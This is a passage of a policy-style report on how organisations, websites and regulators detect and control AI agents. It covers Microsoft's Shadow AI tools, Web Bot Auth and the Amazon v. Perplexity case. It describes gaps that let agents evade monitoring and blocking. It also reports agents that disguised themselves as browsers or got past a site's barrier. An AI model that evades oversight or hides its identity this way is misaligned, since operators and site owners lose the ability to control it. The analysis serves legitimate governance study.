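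There is little evidence of what the restrictions achieved. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reported that people in China began selling uninstallation services on resale sites. This suggests that some users wanted to remove OpenClaw, though they may have been worried about security rather than following orders. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reported that use was growing despite the warnings.

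Lin (2026) wrote in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, a September post on OpenClaw's own blog, that most organisations' IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw by default and that deployment of always-on agents remains limited. Lin was announcing a free version with more security controls, so the post was partly promotional. Official deployment could have stalled while employees kept installing OpenClaw themselves. Counts of installations at one company before and after a ban would be much better evidence, but no company appears to have published any.

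### What Microsoft can detect and what it can block

Microsoft's Shadow AI page, part of its administration website, is meant to help companies find and block agents like the analyst's. In May 2026 it covered only OpenClaw. In documentation dated 25 August, Microsoft (2026) lists seven products:

| Product | What it is | Detection | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Personal agent | Available | Available |
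| ChatGPT Desktop | OpenAI's desktop app | Available | Not available |
| Ollama Desktop | Program for running downloaded models | Available | Not available |
| Poe Desktop | App for using many companies' models | Available | Not available |
| Claw/ZeroClaw | Agents similar to OpenClaw | Available | Not available |
| OpenCode | Open-source coding agent | Available | Not available |
| Claude Desktop | Anthropic's desktop app | Available | Not available |

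The page was still in preview, and Microsoft warned that the list might change.

The retailer can see the analyst's agent on this page only if it is one of the seven. The laptop must run Windows, be enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's software for managing devices, and run Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, its security software. The retailer also needs the E5 licence (the May version required only the cheaper E3) and must opt in to the preview. An administrator can then see how many devices and users have the agent, and when someone last used it. If the retailer also routes the laptop's traffic through a Microsoft service called Global Secure Access, the page shows how much data the agent sent and how many different addresses it contacted, but not what the data contained.

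An administrator can block the agent only if it is OpenClaw. Turning on blocking creates a new Intune policy, which Microsoft says in the May documentation can take between 15 minutes and eight hours to apply. At the 20 actions a minute assumed earlier for the marketing agent, OpenClaw could take 9,600 actions in eight hours. The policy also blocks only "common ways" of running OpenClaw.

OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a program that executes JavaScript code. Microsoft's *Local AI Agent Baseline* describes a related set of Intune settings, including two firewall rules that stop Node.js from making outgoing connections. Each rule applies to a copy of Node.js in one particular folder, so a copy in a third folder would match neither rule. The rules would also block a web developer's harmless tools if they use a copy in one of the two folders. Microsoft warns that the settings may miss some ways of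 running agents and may block other software.

The baseline is also supposed to restrict Linux systems running inside Windows, where an agent could otherwise run. But the documentation lists the default for "Allow the Windows Subsystem For Linux" as "Enabled". Taken literally, this leaves Linux available, so an administrator should check the setting before relying on the restriction.

Defender's list of local agents is longer than the Shadow AI page's. In June, Shteinberg announced that Defender could discover more than 20 kinds of local agent on Windows and macOS, although Microsoft's documentation for the feature mentions only Windows. Defender counts one agent for each combination of user, device and product, so someone running Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device has one entry.

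Defender can also block some agents' actions as they happen, starting with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. According to Microsoft's *Configure AI agent runtime protection*, this works only if the agent supports hooks, the checkpoints described in the previous section. The blocking is aimed at malicious activity, such as an agent following hidden instructions on a web page, so it presumably wouldn't stop an unapproved agent from doing the analyst's ordinary work.

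Since May, companies have also been able to use network controls to limit local agents, including OpenClaw, to approved web destinations, according to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*. These controls could cut an agent off from its model provider even where the Shadow AI page can't block the agent.

In November, Microsoft added a broader response, also in preview. When Intune finds an unapproved agent on a managed device, it marks the device as breaking company rules, and the login system then blocks that device from company data. Burgerhout (2026), in *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, notes that companies already use this arrangement for laptops with outdated software or no encryption. The retailer only needs to know how to detect each product, not how to stop it. The agent keeps running, but neither it nor the analyst can get to company data from that device,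 which at least gives the analyst a reason to uninstall it.

### From a managed laptop to a private server

On a managed laptop, the retailer can allow only approved programs to run. Unlike a list of known agents, this also blocks home-made ones. It would disrupt developers' work, because they constantly install and write new programs. An approved program can still host an unapproved agent, so if the retailer allows Python or browser extensions, it also has to control what people run inside them.

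If the analyst uses a personal laptop, the retailer normally can't search it or remove anything from it. It can see logins to its own systems and, when the laptop is in the office, which services it contacts over the network. The retailer can still refuse to give company data to any device it doesn't manage, which doesn't depend on detecting an agent. That rule also prevents employees from checking work email on their private phones.

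The retailer could compromise by letting personal devices view documents in a browser but not download them. This makes it harder to copy the whole customer list, but an agent that reads the screen can still copy the records one page at a time, as an employee could.

**A contractor's laptop** may be managed by the contractor's firm. That firm might be able to detect and block the agent, but the retailer can only ask it to. A contract can strengthen the request, for example by requiring the firm to ban unapproved agents and show that it checks for them. If the firm ignores these terms, the retailer still can't stop the agent, but it can close the contractor's accounts or end the contract.

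The retailer could instead have contractors work on a remote desktop, a computer on the retailer's servers that contractors see and control through a window on their laptops. The retailer can search that computer for agents and keep files from leaving it. But an agent on a contractor's laptop could still read the window and type into it, and the remote desktop would receive the same clicks and keystrokes as it would from a person.

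The analyst could also move the agent to **a private server**, at home or rented from a cloud company, where it can keep working while the laptop is off. The retailer may notice logins from an unfamiliar address, perhaps a data centre's, and can block that address or withdraw the credentials. If the analyst emails files to the agent instead, the server doesn't need to log in. The retailer could catch the outgoing email, but once the agent has the files, the retailer can't stop it from using them by refusing access.

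So the retailer's control over the agent drops sharply once someone else owns the device, but its control over its own data declines more slowly. Limiting what each account can read or export helps in all four cases, while better detection on laptops mostly helps in the first.

### When the model has no provider

In all of these cases, if OpenClaw uses a hosted model, the model's provider may be able to stop it by closing the analyst's account. A provider can also cut off everyone at once. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to take both models down for all users immediately, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The shutdown also cut off Americans, and any agent set to use either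 model would have had to switch to another or stop working. At the end of the month, Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available and restored Mythos 5 for a small group of approved US organisations.

Nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer can take the files off its website and stop releasing new versions, but existing copies keep working. There is no account to close, and no provider watches for misuse. The user can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If the agent runs on the analyst's own hardware, the retailer can act only through its own systems, and perhaps by talking to the analyst.

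An agent with an open-weight model is easier to stop if a company hosts the model, because the agent still depends on that provider. But the provider has less power than Anthropic had in June. Many companies host open-weight models, so the user can switch to another one that hosts the same model, or download it.

How much this matters depends partly on what a downloaded model can do. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected hosted agents to account for much of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only from companies that hosted them and because hosting is often more convenient. Convenience probably still keeps most office workers on hosted models. Capability is a weaker reason than it looks, because an agent that sorts email or copies customer records only needs a model that is good enough for the task, which may be far from the best available. Nobody can recall a downloaded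 model, so the range of tasks that people can do without a provider only grows as developers release better ones.

Hardware sets a limit on which models people can run at home. A model's parameters take up roughly

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} = \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Users often compress models to four bits per parameter, which makes them somewhat less accurate. At four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes of memory and fits on an ordinary laptop. One with 30 billion needs 15 gigabytes and fits on an expensive laptop. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, before counting the memory it uses while working. Few people own a machine with that much memory, so most who wanted to run such a model themselves would have to rent one.

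### Oversight by computing providers

Chan and colleagues base one of their proposals on this dependence on rented machines. They suggest that computing providers could look for customers who run agents on a large scale and ask them to prove that they have visibility measures in place, such as identifiers or activity logs. Large deployments may do more harm because they can involve vast numbers of agents, and they are easier to notice because they use so much computing power. Someone could avoid the check by buying the hardware, but renting from a cloud company is often cheaper and is already the usual choice for businesses.

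The proposal would give computing providers information, and it could give them control if they refused to serve customers who had no proof. It would do little about the analyst, because a single agent on a rented server uses about as much computing power as many harmless programs do, and one on a home computer has no provider other than the analyst.

Someone running many agents could also try to avoid checks by splitting their processor rentals among several providers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each provider checks only customers who rent at least 100 processors from it, and that providers don't share records. A customer could rent 99 from each of five providers and run 495 without a check. Sharing records would close this gap, but each provider would then learn what customers rent from its competitors.

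Providers could lower the threshold, but they would then have to examine far more customers. For example, a provider might have a million small customers, 1% of whom run agents, and a test that recognises 95% of agents but also flags 5% of everyone else. The test would correctly flag 9,500 customers and wrongly flag 49,500. About five in six flagged customers would have no agent, and the provider would have to question the flagged customers or look more closely at their work to tell which ones did. With a few hundred very large customers, staff could ask each one.

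Monitoring raises privacy problems even without false alarms. Chan and colleagues warn that providers could infer sensitive information about the people they monitor, and that attackers could steal it if security was poor. A handful of companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Governments could also demand the records. Chan and colleagues suggest having several independent parties hold the logs, and requiring providers to disclose what they collect and what governments request. These measures would reduce opportunities for abuse but would still require someone to collect the information.

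They also suggest that visibility may matter more for businesses' use of agents than for personal use. Focusing on business use would spare most private users, and regulators could apply this approach fairly easily to a company's own deployments. The analyst's agent is harder to classify because it does a company's work on a private machine, and a computing provider couldn't tell whether the use was business or personal without looking at what the agent was doing.

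## Agents that use other companies' websites as their users

A shop or bank can't change the settings of a customer's agent, but it can refuse the agent's requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could require agents to carry an identifier, perhaps with evidence that they meet a security standard, and reject requests from agents without one. Airlines, shops and payment companies would each enforce the rule on their own systems, so nobody would have to find the agents first.

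Rules for agents work best where agents use an API, an interface that a service builds for software, because the service issues the API's credentials and can attach conditions to them. But an agent can avoid those conditions by using the service's website as a person would. To apply the rules there, the service has to work out which visitors are agents.

### What a website can learn about a visitor

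The oldest signal between websites and automated visitors is robots.txt, a text file in which a site states which pages those visitors may fetch. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994. In November 2025, Amazon added a rule to its file against ChatGPT-User, which ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding and that bots can ignore it.

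Koster designed robots.txt for crawlers, which go through a site page by page to copy or index it. Some developers think the file shouldn't apply when a person asks for one particular page. Perplexity, for example, writes in its documentation that its tool for fetching pages at a user's request generally ignores robots.txt.

The user-agent string is a line of text that identifies a browser to a website, and an honest developer can put its agent's name there. But any program can send any text, including Chrome's usual string. A website can check the name if the developer also publishes the network addresses its agent uses, because a visitor that identifies itself as ChatGPT-User but connects from an unlisted address is probably an impostor. This check doesn't work for an agent running on a customer's laptop, because the agent connects from the customer's address.

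Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets websites verify a visitor's claim without relying on its address. It works as follows:

1. The agent's developer creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software writes a short statement containing the shop's web address, the time, an expiry time and a label for the key. It signs the statement with the private key and sends it with the request, along with the location of the public key.
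3. The shop's server fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature, the web address and the expiry time.
4. If everything matches, the shop decides whether to serve the agent, limit it or refuse it.

A thief can't use a copied signature at another shop, because the signed statement names this one, and the signature soon expires anyway.

A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's private key signed the request. It doesn't show which customer the agent is acting for or what the customer asked it to do. Showing that would take something like a delegation token. A signature also doesn't show that the developer is trustworthy, since a fraudster can register a website and publish a key too. Signing is easiest for agents that run on their developer's servers, because the private key can stay there. If a developer put the same key in a browser on a million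 laptops, somebody would probably extract it.

A missing signature is very little evidence of whether a visitor is an agent or a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 daily visits, and that 300 of the agents' visits are signed. Agents then make 700 of the 9,700 unsigned visits, or about 7%. The shop can look for them by their behaviour, such as filling in a long form in half a second, but this is only a guess, and the shop will sometimes block a person whose browser fills in forms automatically.

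### Whether agents identify themselves

Most of the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index give websites little information to check. The index found that some developers design their agents to get past anti-bot systems. It doesn't show what share of real visits comes from agents that identify themselves.

Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the robots.txt rules on the university's websites and used 40 days of logs to see how 130 self-identified bots responded (*Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives*, 2025). Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including crawlers for AI search, rarely checked the file. Bots that identify themselves probably comply more often than the rest, so overall compliance may be lower.

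Cloudflare, which sells protection against unwanted bots, ran a more targeted test in August 2025. It set up new websites, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay out, and asked Perplexity's search service about them. Perplexity's answers included details from the sites. ChatGPT, in the same test, read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity switched to bots that posed as Chrome on a Mac. It estimated that these bots made 3–6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network, compared with 20–25 million under Perplexity's own name. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

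Both tests mostly concern software that reads pages. There is much less evidence about agents that log in and buy things. Developers have a reason not to identify these agents, because shops can block the ones that identify themselves. This was part of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that the courts call the Assistant. When a customer asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, on the facts before the appeals court, only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent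 string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. If the complaint is accurate, Amazon's enforcement point was not enough to stop a developer determined to get past it.

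In a letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity was hiding the agent and making security risks harder to manage. It also objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity said it stored login details only on the customer's computer, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

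Perplexity and Amazon disagreed about whose permission an agent needs. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, so a customer who may buy shoes on Amazon may have software do it. Amazon argues that the owner of a store decides who enters. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants and should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

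In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The injunction required Perplexity to stay out of password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

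On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one accessing Amazon. The requests came from the customer's browser, so the customer accessed Amazon, not Perplexity. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals for using an agent.

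The ruling favoured Perplexity but did not endorse its claim that users may delegate anything they may do themselves. The court decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not rule on whether Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

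Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their sites, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported the request because the ruling left it unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused the request on 10 September.

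Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court on a point that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could show that those servers contacted its store directly, the August ruling might no longer protect Perplexity. For now, the case is back in the district court, and the appeals court's ruling leaves Comet free to shop on Amazon.

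Contract law may suit Amazon better. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public pages from LinkedIn did not break the CFAA. It then lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the user agreement, and accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction. But hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's terms, while Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to its users, not to companies such as Perplexity, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon would therefore have to show that Perplexity accepted those terms itself, or find another basis for holding it responsible for its customers' breaches. Suing the customers would be legally simpler, but Amazon would be suing people who are trying to buy from it.

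Amazon can block an agent without winning in court. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Muse's users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating the store's conditions. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use these details without seeing them. If Muse doesn't identify itself, Amazon must have found another way to recognise it. That method may not work for long, as Amazon learned with Comet.

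The August ruling may also make agents harder to recognise. Ropes & Gray advises developers that an agent is less likely to raise problems under the CFAA if it contacts the website from the user's device rather than from the developer's servers. A cautious developer might therefore put the agent in the user's browser, where it is harder for websites to identify than in the cloud because its requests come from a home IP address and are harder to sign.

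### Who should decide whether a customer may use an agent

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat the dispute as an economic question about who controls how people use their accounts. They define a delegation right as a user's authority to have software use privileges the user already has in an account. The user can withdraw this authority at any time, and the software can do only what the user could do in the account.

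If the platform decides which agents may use its site, it can keep out unsafe ones, but it can also wait until a developer has adapted an agent to the site and then demand a share of the proceeds. Economists call this hold-up, and developers who expect it will invest less. If the user decides, hold-up is less of a problem, but developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or to other people. Zhang and Xu favour a third arrangement, certified delegation. Under it, a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met requirements such as clear authorisation from the user, records that others can audit, and limits on its requests and data collection. The platform could still refuse any other agent.

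Their model divides the gains by Shapley value. The user, the developer and the platform each get the average of what they add to the deal across the six orders in which they could join it one at a time. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the right to refuse matters.

Suppose an agent for the retailer's shop would create gains of 90, and adapting it to the shop would cost its developer 35. If the shop can refuse the agent, there are no gains unless all three parties join, so each gets 90 / 3 = 30. The developer would lose 5, so it doesn't build the agent.

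Now suppose customers have a right to use agents, and a customer and the developer can create gains of 60 without the shop's help. The developer adds 60 in one of the six orders, 90 in two and nothing in three, so its share is

$$\frac{60 + 90 + 90}{6} = 40$$

The developer makes a profit of 5 and builds the agent. If the agent also does 20 of harm to other people, which the developer could prevent by spending 4, certification gives the developer a financial reason to prevent it that it would otherwise lack.

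| Who decides | Developer's share | Developer's costs | Harm to others | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | 30 | 35 | None, because nobody builds the agent | 0 |
| The customer | 40 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| The customer, if the agent has a certificate | 40 | 39 | 0 | 51 |

The ranking depends on these numbers. If the harm were more than 55, for instance, an uncertified agent would be worse than no agent. Zhang and Xu likewise find that platform control is more attractive where privacy or system security matters most. Their own simulations are illustrations rather than estimates, so they don't show which arrangement would be best for Amazon.

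It isn't clear that Comet would qualify for a certificate. Zhang and Xu's right does not cover agents that override access controls, and Amazon accuses Comet of overriding one in August 2025. Perplexity could reply that the barrier was the kind of refusal that certification should prevent. An independent certifier could settle this, but if Amazon wrote the requirements, it could regain its veto by making them impossible to meet.

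### Whether refusing agents strengthens large companies

A rule against unidentified agents could strengthen large platforms by letting them decide which shopping tools their customers use. Amazon has reasons besides security to want that power. Practical Ecommerce reports that Amazon earned $47 billion from advertising services in the first nine months of 2025, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the adverts. Amazon is also building its own shopping agents. One of them, Buy for Me, can buy from other retailers inside Amazon's app, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*.

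Perplexity argued on appeal that Amazon was trying to stifle competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief with Mozilla and others supporting the appeal. The appeals court was sympathetic to Perplexity, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon's security complaints could still be true, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects its customers.

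The rule could also favour established developers. Anyone can publish a key under Web Bot Auth, but a shop that receives a valid signature from an unknown developer still has to decide whether to trust it, and the easy choice is to accept only a short list of well-known companies. If thousands of shops left that decision to a few security firms, those firms would in effect decide which agents could use much of the web, and someone with a home-made agent might never get on a list. Certification can have the same effect. In the example above, if a certificate cost 6 instead of 4, the small developer would lose 1 and give up, while a large company could spread the cost over many shops.

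People who aren't shopping could lose access too. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned the appeals court that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking laws would discourage journalism and research (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). A reporter who uses software to check whether a store charges customers different prices may have good reason not to disclose the software.

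The seriousness of the objection depends on who refuses and what they refuse. If a small shop turns agents away, customers who want to use one can shop elsewhere. They have fewer alternatives to a dominant store, so it should have to give better reasons if it excludes every outside agent while promoting its own. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, sees no easy answer, because website owners need to be able to keep out attackers but will claim more power than they need. If courts let them enforce every restriction in their terms, people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without checking whether they had permission.

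The retailer can avoid part of the problem by limiting actions rather than visitors. It could cap the number of orders from one account in an hour, or ask for confirmation by text message before sending an expensive order to a new address. A bank can do the same with large payments to new recipients. These limits need no list of approved developers and apply equally to people, a large company's agent and a home-made one. They won't catch an agent that misunderstands its user and buys one pair of the wrong shoes, because that order looks like any other.

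## What visibility achieves without control

A shop that caps orders per account can limit agents it has never identified. Often, though, someone knows about an agent but cannot refuse its actions. That knowledge can still change what happens, provided it reaches someone who can act on it.

### How knowledge leads to action

The most direct use of visibility is to trace an incident to whoever is responsible. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator that receives complaints about an agent running financial scams. If the agent's transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the deployer and ask them to investigate the agent or shut it down. The agent then stops only if the deployer agrees or a court can force them to stop it. Tracing works well on the retailer's analyst, who would probably uninstall an agent to keep their job, but badly on a deployer in another country who gave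 a false name.

A company that knows about a leak can also warn the people affected. If the marketing agent has copied 5,000 customer records to an outside computer, the retailer can't get them back, but it can tell the customers, who can change their passwords and watch their accounts. The retailer relies on the customers and their banks to act. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that US state laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches reduced the identity theft that breaches cause by about 6%. The benefit is small, perhaps because the warning comes after the theft and people can do little about a leaked date of birth.

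Operators may behave better if they expect someone to identify them. Let $p$ be the chance that someone identifies the operator of a harmful agent, $q$ the chance that someone then imposes a penalty, and $F$ the size of the penalty. An operator who cares only about money will go ahead if the gain is larger than

$$p \times q \times F$$

Suppose the misuse would earn 150 and the penalty is 1,000. If the chance of identifying the operator, $p$, is 20% and the chance of penalising an identified operator, $q$, is 10%, the expected penalty is 20. Perfect identification would raise it to 100, and the misuse would still be profitable. If authorities also penalised 20% of the operators they identified, the expected penalty would be 200 and the misuse would be unprofitable. Real operators also worry about losing customers, which can happen without a regulator but only if customers notice the misuse.

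Inside an organisation, a list of agents can show where controls are missing. In the earlier example, 26 of the retailer's 76 known agents used neither company credentials nor the gateway, so its security team knows where to start. But the team may have no authority to change those agents. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports the same problem with ordinary software flaws, which security staff often find but then depend on the IT department to fix.

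Regulators can use statistics to find problems that no single company could see in its own records. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give an example from hiring: if a few AI systems screen job applications for many employers, one system's bias could keep the same candidate out of every employer that uses it. They also report that monitoring in other industries works better when someone has the power to act on the findings. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines in use, and can add a warning label or take a drug off the market. A regulator that had statistics about agents but no such powers could only publish the statistics. These would also leave out many agents on privately owned hardware, because there would be too many small hosts to collect data from.

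### When disclosure changes behaviour

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. One is that transparency can be disconnected from power. If nobody can punish or shame the people whose conduct is exposed, exposure may produce only cynicism. Another is that seeing a system is different from understanding it. A provider could answer the retailer's questions about the marketing agent with ten million lines of complete logs that would be almost useless to the retailer.

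Ananny and Crawford suggest looking across a system, at the people and institutions that keep it working, as well as inside it. For an agent, that would include who pays for its model account and which services accept its credentials. Someone might also be able to stop the agent at these points. Their argument is conceptual, though, and doesn't show how often transparency fails in practice.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe successful disclosure as a cycle. An organisation discloses information, people use it to make different choices, and the organisation notices those choices and changes what it does. The cycle can break at any step. In a 2006 study with Elena Fagotto, they compared eight American disclosure systems and concluded that, for disclosure to work, the information has to become part of the everyday decisions of both its users and the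 organisations that disclose it.

A common example in this research is Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. Diners see the grade while deciding whether to go in, and owners can see when a poor grade drives customers away. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found that this result didn't hold up, because a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and nearby counties that changed nothing showed the same apparent improvement. So even a disclosure system with a nearly ideal design may have had little effect on health.

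Agents make one step of the cycle easier because software can check disclosures automatically. Few shoppers would look up an agent in a registry before buying shoes, but a shop's server could check an agent's ID on every visit. But if the shop refuses agents with bad records, the disclosure works because the shop has an enforcement point. The next step, the developers' response, is harder. A developer whose agent identifies itself may lose business to one whose agent passes as a person, so a disclosure rule can lead developers to disclose less.

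### Finding computers and fixing them

Two directives from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) allow an unusually close comparison between a duty to fix security flaws and a duty to look for them. Both are binding on federal civilian agencies. Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, created a public list of software flaws that attackers were already exploiting and set deadlines for fixing them. Directive 23-01 followed in October 2022, after a hacking campaign through the company SolarWinds had shown how little of the government's networks CISA could see.

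| | Directive 23-01 | Directive 22-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Search for networked devices every 7 days and start checking them for flaws every 14 days | Fix each listed flaw, normally within two weeks, or six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021 |
| Reporting | Send the results to a shared dashboard within 72 hours | Report progress on each listed flaw |
| If the agency can't finish in time | Start the next scan anyway | Take the machine off the network |

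The table draws on CISA's *BOD 22-01*, CISA's (2022) guidance on the later Directive 23-01, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Directive Improves Asset Visibility, Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks*. Directive 23-01 added no deadlines for fixing what agencies found, according to Forrester's *CISA Releases Directives On Asset Discovery And Vulnerability Enumeration*. CISA grants no waivers under 22-01.

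The best evidence on the deadlines comes from organisations that could read the same public list but didn't have to follow it. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, 2023) reported that the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. The second group had the information but no duty to act on it, so the 31% is a rough guide to what information can do alone.

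The comparison is rough because CISA was reporting on its own programme and gave no starting levels. Federal agencies also differ from town councils in money and staff. Directive 23-01 was in force for part of the period, so better searches may explain some of the federal improvement.

Edwards, who works for the security-ratings company Bitsight, used scans of the whole internet and found a gap in the same direction. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a listed flaw on time, an average difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. The scans covered only internet-facing systems and about a fifth of the listed flaws.

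These improvements came without penalties for missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. A clear duty and regular reports to a body with authority may therefore be enough to add something to a list, but they did not ensure that the work got done, since agencies missed nearly half of those one-week deadlines.

Agents are a harder case. CISA lists a flaw only if it has an identifying number and a known remedy, because information does little good "unless there's something to act on". An unapproved agent usually has neither. The agencies can also unplug the machines they control, but the retailer can't unplug its marketing agent's cloud provider. Even directive 23-01 leaves out software that outside companies run as a service and containers (the short-lived environments in which many programs run), and agents commonly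 run in both.

### What auditors found in federal AI inventories

Federal agencies must also publish yearly inventories of their own uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the early inventories in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. GAO found that only five agencies gave complete information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories, and two had listed things that they later decided weren't AI.

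The lists then nearly doubled in a year at 11 agencies that GAO reviewed in July 2025, from 571 reported AI uses to 1,110. Some of the increase could be better reporting rather than more AI, and the totals don't show how much.

Entries missing from an AI inventory can matter more than incomplete ones. In March 2026, GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, listed 126 AI uses in its inventory but left out several contractor-supplied AI tools that help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the agency would benefit. Several bodies oversaw individual uses, but none managed AI investments across the agency, so it is unclear who would have acted on a better list. The Small Business Administration published no inventories for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first public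 inventory, in March 2026, had seven entries.

An inventory can also meet its requirements and still reveal little. In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). One entry covers Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. Asked whether it monitors the app for harm to people's rights, the department answered "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results or error rate. An earlier audit by the department's inspector general had found that the department left 66 AI uses out of public reporting without formal justification.

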